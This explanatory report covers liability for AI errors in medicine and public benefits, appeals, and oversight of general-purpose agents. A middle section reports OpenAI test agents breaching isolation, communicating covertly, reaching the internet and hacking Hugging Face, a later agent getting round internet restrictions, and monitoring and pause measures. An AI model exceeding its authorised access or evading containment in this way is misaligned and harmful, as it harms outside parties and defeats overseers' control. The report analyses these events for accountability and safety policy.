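Under *strict product liability*, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this rule to software. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this applies whether the customer installs the software or uses it over the internet. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected the date in May 2026.

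The patient still has to prove a defect, his injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once he has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, in a form he can understand. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned. If a defect is established and the injury is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court presumes the causal link too.

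Another presumption applies most directly to opaque systems. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, the court must presume whichever of them the patient shows to be "likely", or both. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. If courts take "likely" to mean a probability above 50%, this last presumption will not help the 100 patients with a 20% chance each.

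The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the developer has. A company that never kept logs has none to hand over, so under this duty alone, companies could benefit from keeping poor records. The AI Act's postponed logging requirements should remove that advantage once they apply, because a court can also presume a defect when a mandatory safety rule is broken.

A missed tumour does not prove that the software was defective, because even a very good system misses some. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court has to consider the product's ability to go on learning after its release and, if its whole purpose is to prevent harm, any failure to prevent it. The patient might compare the system's miss rate with the rate in its documentation. A 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may still help him. The court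 held that if a series of pacemakers had an abnormally high risk of failure, every pacemaker in it could count as defective, without proof that the individual device was faulty. The same reasoning could apply to a faulty version of a model, though the patient would still need to show that the defect caused his injury.

Developers are normally not liable for defects that arise after a product's release. The European Union has removed this defence where the defect comes from an update the manufacturer controls, or from the lack of a safety update. Developers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could become a common defence for opaque models, but it should fail if ordinary testing would have revealed the defect.

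The radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. If both the hospital and the developer are at fault, the patient can pursue the developer for his full loss and leave the two to settle their shares. A contract cannot limit what he can recover, so terms like Doctronic's $200 cap would not apply to a claim of this kind. He has three years to sue from the time he knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The final deadline is normally ten years after the product's release, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

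### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover a wrongly refused loan, a lost benefit or discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to help people who claimed that somebody's fault had caused such harm. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had led to the system's output. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives the example of a job applicant whom a recruitment system discriminates against.

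The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts. It published the formal withdrawal in October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The applicant can still sue under national law and anti-discrimination rules, but without the help with proof that the proposal would have provided.

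Many countries were also late in writing the product liability directive into national law. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counts only two finished countries in early November, but it omits the German act and treats Lithuania's as unfinished. Ireland promised to meet the deadline but had not published a draft when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December. A patient in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot use the directive against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with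 the directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to sue the state for the loss.

National laws will differ in some ways. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not let developers plead that a defect was undiscoverable, and that the Finnish and Swedish drafts make it easier for patients to show that they face difficulties of proof. Germany's parliament allowed courts to order disclosure from third parties too, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). At a hearing in April, consumer advocates had asked that patients also be able to obtain evidence before suing, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little practical need for this, since a company that expects a disclosure order has reason to hand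 over evidence early. He may be too optimistic about patients who cannot afford to sue without first seeing the evidence. One of the patients who sued over the TruDi surgical system had tried and failed to get evidence in advance.

Britain is further behind. Its Consumer Protection Act of 1987 may not cover software supplied on its own. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed counting software and AI as products. The commission's *Product liability* page gives a consultation deadline of 14 January 2027, and Legal 500 expects a final report in late 2027. The commission's terms of reference, quoted by the law firm Freshfields, include the difficulty that AI is "opaque even to experts or AI developers". Northern Ireland, however, has to adopt the EU's rules under post-Brexit arrangements.

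In June 2026, the Medical Protection Society, which defends British doctors and pays claims against them, warned that doctors may bear liability for other people's products. The society has a financial interest, but its concern is consistent with current law. A patient knows who treated him and can prove negligence by asking another doctor what the first should have done, without seeing any software. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* reported in 2020 that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. State schemes pay most negligence claims against the National Health Service, so in public hospitals the cost would fall largely on the health service rather than the individual doctor.

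### How jurors judge a doctor who overruled the AI

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent. Michael Bernstein and his co-authors tested how a radiologist's use of AI affects that decision in *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026). In the scenario, as described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a 50-year-old patient arrives with signs of a stroke. The AI flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives a clot-dissolving drug, which worsens a bleed the radiologist had missed and causes permanent brain damage.

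The researchers randomly assigned 282 adults to one of two versions. When the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it, 106 of 142 participants (nearly 75%) found against him. When he read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) found against him. The gap was 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). The 53% was close to the share who found against him in scenarios where he had used no AI.

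The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, and the radiologist rejected the same correct warning. Participants may reasonably have thought two readings showed more care. But a hospital could adopt double reading because it looks good in court, without checking whether it finds more bleeds. The participants also judged a written case online, without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors. The result may not hold when the AI also misses the abnormality.

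In an earlier experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which a doctor followed or rejected an AI's recommendation and the decision led to harm. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more leniently if she had followed it. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice gave her no similar protection. If real juries think the same way, a doctor is safest from liability when she, the AI and ordinary practice all agree. That would discourage her from overruling the AI when it recommends standard care for the rare patient who needs something else.

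People also blame hospitals. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), by Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and others, reports two experiments, with 299 and 602 people. According to the University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, participants were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when a harmful event involved AI than when it involved only a physician. The reaction was weaker when the physician had actively worked with the AI instead of just relying on it. Intentions in an experiment are a poor guide to how many people would sue, but the result gives hospitals a reason to keep doctors visibly involved, even if their review is only nominal.

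Doctors and the public seem to assign responsibility differently. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, a small survey, 38% of junior doctors thought the clinician alone was responsible for harm involving AI, and none chose the developer alone. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 110 of 146 respondents would hold the hospital responsible for errors by unsupervised AI. Neither group can settle who should pay, but a hospital can at least tell its staff and patients its own rules beforehand.

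### Sharing the cost

Each liability rule rewards a different kind of caution. Negligence encourages doctors to do what their colleagues do, which protects patients if normal practice is good but otherwise slows improvement. Maliha and colleagues point out that patients could sue hospitals for adopting a poor system or for failing to adopt a good one. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for faults that only they can find, but it can also make them raise prices or withdraw products that would help more people than they hurt.

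Shared liability is meant to match each party's share to what it controls. A hospital in Shenzhen divides liability this way in its rules, according to *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine*. The developers answer for proven design flaws, insufficient training data and known errors they fail to correct. The hospital is responsible for deployment, training and logs. A clinician is liable for harm if she skips the required check or overrides a correct recommendation. When both she and the AI were wrong, a panel that includes independent experts divides the responsibility.

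The rule on overriding could backfire. A clinician who rejects correct advice answers for any harm herself, while one who carries out the required check and then accepts wrong advice gets a shared review. If she is unsure, agreeing is safer for her, which encourages the automation bias that her check should counteract. Requiring proof of a design flaw also protects the developer when the system is opaque. Few governments have set their own rules. Becker's Hospital Review cites a World Health Organization (WHO) survey from November 2025 in which only four countries in the WHO's European region, fewer than one in ten, had liability standards for AI errors.

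Hospitals and vendors can also divide the cost by contract. In an *indemnity* clause, one party promises to cover the other's liability. A vendor's promise is useful to a hospital if the vendor can afford to keep it, but a large vendor may instead make a small clinic cover the vendor's mistakes. Either way, the contract should decide only who ends up paying, not whether the patient is compensated.

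Insurance can pay for a serious injury when a start-up could not. It can also improve safety if the insurer charges less to companies that keep logs, test their updates and report incidents. But an insurer needs past claims to set an accurate price, and new systems have few. Some insurers would rather not cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An institution should therefore read the exclusions before it relies on a vendor's certificate of insurance.

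### Compensation without fault

A *no-fault scheme* pays injured people whether or not anyone was careless. New Zealand has had one for accidents since 1974, and it now covers injuries from medical treatment. Maliha and colleagues describe narrower American schemes for vaccine injuries and, in Florida and Virginia, for certain birth injuries. Florida's scheme collects money from physicians and charges a fee for each birth. Maliha and colleagues suggest that similar schemes could suit opaque AI, because a fund could pay without proof of exactly what caused the error.

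The fund would still have to decide which injuries qualify. The man with lung cancer was ill before anyone read his X-ray, so the fund would need to estimate how much the delay had harmed him. In Florida, disputes about whom the scheme covers have led to duplicate lawsuits. Denmark's scheme for patients pays if an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury, or if equipment failed. A missed tumour might qualify if such a specialist would have seen it, without any argument about software.

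No-fault compensation weakens the incentive to prevent injuries if every developer pays the same fee. Suppose two AI products each read 100,000 scans a year. One causes 10 injuries and the other 40, and a compensation fund pays €200,000 for each injury. A common fee of €50 per scan would cover the total, but the safer product's developer would pay part of the compensation for injuries the other product caused. If each developer pays only for injuries its own product causes, the fees are €20 and €80 per scan.

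The fund can also pay the patient first and then recover the money from whoever is liable. State health bodies in Denmark, Iceland and France do this with manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). This is probably the best arrangement for opaque systems, because the patient does not have to wait for a technical dispute to end, and a public body that handles many claims can hire experts and notice when the same version has injured several patients. The EU directive lets countries use such schemes for victims who cannot obtain compensation, for example because the manufacturer is insolvent, but does not require them.

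Injured patients may want more than money. Few of the Norwegian patients interviewed for *The struggle against perceived negligence* had received an apology or a detailed explanation, and patients in effect had to prove for themselves that something had gone wrong. English hospitals have been legally required since 2014 to tell patients about serious harm and apologise. A hospital can do both before anyone has worked out why the software failed.

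### Three failures in public benefits

A compensation fund can do little when an agency wrongly demands money or stops a benefit and then denies the mistake. In Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, agencies made thousands of such mistakes and took years to correct them.

Australian welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight. Under the Robodebt scheme, the government took annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what people had reported. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. She then has to find payslips that may be several years old, or repay money she does not owe. Staff had previously obtained this evidence from employers.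 By leaving that step to recipients, the government could increase its checks from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The government's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was not a lawful way to establish a debt. In 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, repeatedly ruled that such debts had no legal basis. The department did not appeal against his decisions, which were not public, and kept sending the same demands to other people. It conceded only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case. By then it had raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against more than 430,000 people.

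The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk factor, and that staff did not learn why an applicant scored high. But much of the harm came from people applying a rule that parents who could not document a small part of their costs had to repay the whole benefit, so a gap of €500 could cost a family €10,000. Fraud teams also stopped payments to entire groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, without using the model. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

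In Michigan, a computer system called MiDAS checked unemployment claims for discrepancies and could find people guilty of fraud without human involvement. It sent claimants questionnaires, often to online accounts they no longer used, and treated silence as guilt. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed about 62,800 fraud findings and overturned 85% of the roughly 40,200 that the system had made alone. The findings in which staff had taken some part held up better, but the agency still overturned 44% of them.

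| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Simple averaging rule | Opaque risk model for choosing cases; strict repayment rule applied by people | Automated rules |
| What failed | Annual income could not show fortnightly income | Suspicion and minor gaps in paperwork led to full repayment | Discrepancies and silence counted as fraud |
| Who had to prove the error | Recipients, with old payslips | Parents, with receipts for all their costs | Claimants, usually within 10 days |
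| Time to correction | About 4 years to the court case; a further A$475 million settlement in 2025 | About 5 years from mass stoppages in 2014 to the court's change of course; compensation still under way in 2025 | 2 years until automatic findings stopped; 10 years until a court approved a $20 million settlement |

Only the Dutch case involved an opaque model, and even there a rule that people could read and understand caused much of the harm. Anyone who understood Australian benefits could have seen the flaw in averaging, and several people pointed it out. Transparency therefore does not ensure that errors are corrected if an agency can ignore what it learns. With an opaque model, the people affected would have had the same burden of proof but could not have identified the flaw.

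### UnitedHealth and the patients who did not appeal

Private institutions can create a similar problem. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need nursing home care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the estates of two former patients sued, alleging that the company used the tool to cut off care against doctors' advice and pressed staff to keep patients' stays close to the tool's predictions. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for planning care. The allegations remain unproven, but in February 2025 a federal judge allowed the claims for breach of contract to proceed and dismissed others.

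The plaintiffs claim an error rate of 90%, because patients won about 90% of their appeals. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% does not measure how often the tool is wrong. But if only one in five of the 99,800 unappealed refusals was wrong, almost 20,000 patients lost care they were entitled to. An institution that judges its system by the number of successful appeals would count only 180 errors.

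### What makes an appeal work

People can appeal a decision only if they know about it. A usable notice states the decision, the data behind it, the role of any automated system, and the person to contact. It also has to reach the person concerned, which Michigan's messages to abandoned accounts did not. The deadline for appealing should therefore run from the day the person receives the notice. Patients in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* wanted ways to object to AI judgements based on flawed data and have them corrected. The institution should also bear the burden of proof when it demands money or alleges fraud, because it chose the method and usually has more power to obtain records.

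The reviewer needs authority to change the result and access to evidence the system did not use. A reviewer who could only check whether the software followed its rules would have upheld every Robodebt demand. The reviewer should also be able to decide that the rule itself is wrong, or at least refer that question to someone who can.

Where possible, institutions should suspend a harmful decision while an appeal is pending. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not stop a family's welfare payments before giving it a hearing, because the family might have nothing else to live on. Six years later, the Court declined to extend this rule to disability benefits. Continuing to pay has a limited cost. If 100 people appeal against losing €600 a month and the agency takes two months to decide, it pays out €120,000. If 30 of them win, it owed them €36,000 of this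 anyway, and it may have to recover up to €84,000 from the others. If it stops paying at once, those 30 people each go without €1,200 that they may need for rent. Continued payment also gives the agency a reason to decide quickly. The case for suspending a refusal of medical care is stronger still, because a patient who has left the nursing home and fallen cannot get the lost weeks of care back.

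When an appeal succeeds, the institution should also look for other people affected by the same fault. Australia's tribunal corrected individual debts while the department kept producing more. A rule could require any agency that loses an appeal because of its method to either suspend that method or publicly challenge the ruling in a higher court. Becker's Hospital Review suggests that hospitals plan how they would review patients who may have been affected by an AI failure.

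This search takes less work after a software error than after a human one. Suppose the hospital that missed the man's tumour has 40,000 chest X-rays from when it used the faulty version. Once the developer has corrected the software, the hospital can run the new version on all of them. If the new version flags 800 images that the old one marked as normal, a radiologist who spends three minutes on each can check them in 40 hours. Some of those patients may have tumours that a surgeon can still remove.

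## Do these methods work for general-purpose models and agents?

The hospital can search its old X-rays for missed tumours because its software did only one job. A *general-purpose model*, such as the language model behind a chatbot, may summarise a referral letter, write a computer program and explain a lease in the same hour. Some of these models also work as *agents*: they run programs, send messages and change records to complete a task, often in hundreds of steps that nobody reviews. Limits, monitoring and the power to stop a system matter at least as much for agents as for an X-ray reader, but testing an agent beforehand reveals much less.

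### No fixed set of cases to test

A test that finds no errors limits how high a system's error rate could be only if the test cases resemble future ones. A hospital can test a system on last year's chest X-rays because next year's will be similar, but no one can draw a representative sample of future requests to a general-purpose model, because users keep finding new things to do with it. Suppose a developer tests a model on 3,000 tasks and finds no serious errors, but 5% of real requests are of kinds missing from the test. The result rules out error rates above about 0.1% on the other 95% of requests. The model could still fail on every request of the missing kinds, so its overall error rate could be as high as about 5%.

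Agents can also make mistakes at any step. If an agent has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and the mistakes are independent, it will get through 100 steps without one only about 37% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the developer would have to cut the error rate per step to about 0.05%. An agent that notices and corrects some of its mistakes will get the task right more often than this, but one mistake can also lead to the next. Suppose a clinic asks an agent to tidy its medication lists. The agent mistakes an old discharge letter for the latest one, restores a drug that a doctor has stopped, tells the pharmacy, and books a blood test to monitor the drug. A reviewer who sees only the finished record will find that the medication list, the message to the pharmacy and the blood test all agree.

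Running many agents at once makes rare behaviour likely. If each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something dangerous, there is about an 86% chance that at least one agent will do it in a test with 20,000 agents. An agent that can reach the internet may also harm people who have never used it. Those people get no notice and can't ask for a human instead.

A clinic can avoid some of these problems by giving a general-purpose model a narrow job. The lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, advises companies to consider restricting what AI systems may do and setting up ways to suspend them. The clinic could let its agent read records and draft changes, but require a clinician's approval before it saves or sends anything. If only 3 of 100 steps affect anything outside the draft, the clinician approves 3 steps instead of 100, though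 she also needs to see the letter they are based on. Developers are less able to narrow a new model's job, because they test it partly to find out the worst it can do.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they communicated with one another and reached the internet. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

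OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. When agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the agents' message board. The security team fixed the problems it had found, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

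Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI, which was running the agents. The break-in began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they found out when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it already had. OpenAI then promptly announced its involvement on 21 July.

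OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They might have caught the agents in time, but the company did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That claim may be optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring since July, partly with hindsight. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what a model is doing.

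The tests also ran without many of the protections in OpenAI's public products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A developer may be right to remove such protections to learn what the model could do without them. But the test environment must then contain whatever the model does, so it needs closer monitoring than a public product.

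The choice of tasks added to the danger. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. A system that can abstain passes hard cases to a person, but these agents rarely gave up. OpenAI now says it is rewarding models for recognising an impossible task and stopping safely.

### Stopping and starting again

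After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. In this kind of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. On 26 August, the company was still holding back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

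It also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is sensible because nobody has to prove that something is wrong before pausing the activity. Thirty minutes may still be too long for software, as it would have been at Knight Capital. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

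Despite the new measures, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training again got round restrictions on internet access in September, and OpenAI announced a broader pause covering most work in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI had stopped the affected run, which suggests that detection had improved more than prevention.

### What could outside investigators see?

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and questioned nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote, and a copy of the agents' messages. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random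 and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

This was much more access than outsiders usually get after an AI failure, but the investigators could not test the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would prevent another one. Nearly all their data came from 7 July or later, so they could not assess the missed warnings in May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7–13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything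 important.

Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the break-in. Wijk and colleagues caught several errors in its analysis, expected more, and could not rule out that it had misled them. A model from another developer would have had no part in the incident, but using one would have required OpenAI to let a competitor's product process its confidential records.

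According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had said in an earlier post that a full investigation should trace the behaviour back to particular training runs where possible and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause. That could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower inquiry could publish the basic facts first. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR and Redwood's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. For incidents above a set severity, the commenter wanted the law to impose the access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have. The August inquiry supports that proposal. The investigators could establish what the agents had done because OpenAI cooperated, but they could not assess the company's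 remedies, which matter most to potential future victims.

### Restricted and delayed releases

Developers can also limit who gets a dangerous capability. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on its own scale. It said that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. This restriction makes it harder for customers to misuse the model, but it also prevents security staff outside the group from using those abilities to find weaknesses in their own systems. The restriction would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were working inside OpenAI.

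Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the test and the passing score, and it can reverse the decision without outside approval. Withholding the model from customers also does not reduce the risk of using it internally.

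Anthropic has started to limit its internal work as well. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model. According to the Japanese-language article *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), in Mynavi News, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January 2027 to improve security and the model's behaviour, and will wait longer if the improvements are inadequate by then. It is also testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, during which its researchers may use the model for safety work but not to make the next model more capable. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as the one Anthropic is testing.

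### Safety cases

Developers could instead be required to explain, before a test or release begins, why it is safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case, and the platform may not operate until the regulator has accepted it.

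The method suits general-purpose models because the argument for safety does not have to rest on an average error rate. A developer might argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, that barriers would contain it if it tried to cause harm, or that its training has made it trustworthy. The first argument becomes harder to make as models improve, and nobody knows how to prove the third, so much of the case depends on containment.

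A safety case for OpenAI's July test might have claimed that the agents could not harm outsiders. The supporting claims would have been that the agents could not reach the internet, that they could not work together, and that staff would notice and stop them if either barrier failed. OpenAI had some evidence for the first two claims because it had tested its barriers, but one of its teams had seen both fail in May. The third claim would have required monitors that were not running. A reader who asked for evidence of each claim and had access to the team's observations could have found the barrier failures and the lack of monitoring without understanding how the model reasoned.

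The same document might have reassured everybody if the people who wrote it had also reviewed it. Banks' reviews of their own models have the same weakness. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an official review, reported in 2009 that the manufacturer had left about 40% of the identified hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and that the Ministry of Defence had accepted the work anyway. Many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. So besides signing off, a reviewer has to be willing to search for missing hazards and able to reject the case.

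AI developers usually judge their own safety arguments, and some are poorly supported. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely but doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong.

### Voluntary commitments

Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI made a similar pledge. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks the companies are giving less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An embedded evaluator might have heard about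 the warnings in May and asked why nobody had acted on them, but could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with six technology companies on 29 September, also relies on audits. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the companies agree to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties, puts no agency in charge and sets no standard for the audits. Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer, asks in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (2026) who will audit the auditors. The question is fair because, without a standard, one auditor might only confirm that a company has monitors, while another might check whether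 the monitors are running on every dangerous test.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date.

### Who can compel a halt?

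The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, assess and reduce Europe-wide risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission might have had no power over the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

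American states have acted before Congress. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both laws, along with one in California, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The only powers to suspend dangerous systems that it mentions are in federal bills that have not passed. If the state laws contain no such power, officials can act against a company that hides an incident or skips an audit, but can't stop a training run that looks dangerous.

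| Measure | Main duty | Who can compel a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access to the company's work | Only the company |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside audit and a board review | Only the company |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks and report incidents | The European Commission, for models on the EU market |
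| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports, from January 2027 | No suspension power in Tam's overview |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, incident reports and, from 2028, annual audits | No suspension power in Tam's overview |

An annual audit is also slow for this kind of failure. The Hugging Face attack began within a week of the tests resuming, and a company may release several models between two audits. An audit before the attack could still have found that OpenAI had no clear rule for passing on warnings.

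Amodei would go further than these state laws. Under his proposals, as Mynavi News summarises them, the authorities could block a dangerous model's release and also its training or use inside the company. A company that met the safety rules would still be liable for harm caused by its negligence. OpenAI has also asked Congress for binding rules, including independent assessment and tests that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It supports a bill on audits too, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

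Whether any of this becomes law depends partly on the president. Both parties have shown interest in requiring ways to shut down AI systems (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

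### The case against tighter limits

Trump opposes rules that could hinder the AI industry, which he regards as essential to global competition and the American stock market. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged "self-policing" instead. Others doubt that regulators could write good rules. John Bailey, who wrote the report for the Washington think tank AEI, argues that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, so governments should start by making companies publish their safety commitments and then hold them to those commitments. Mondaq adds that developers have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that a list of required safeguards could soon become outdated.

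In his November essay, Amodei argues that completely halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Some critics think he concedes too little. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control and says he has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to impose one.

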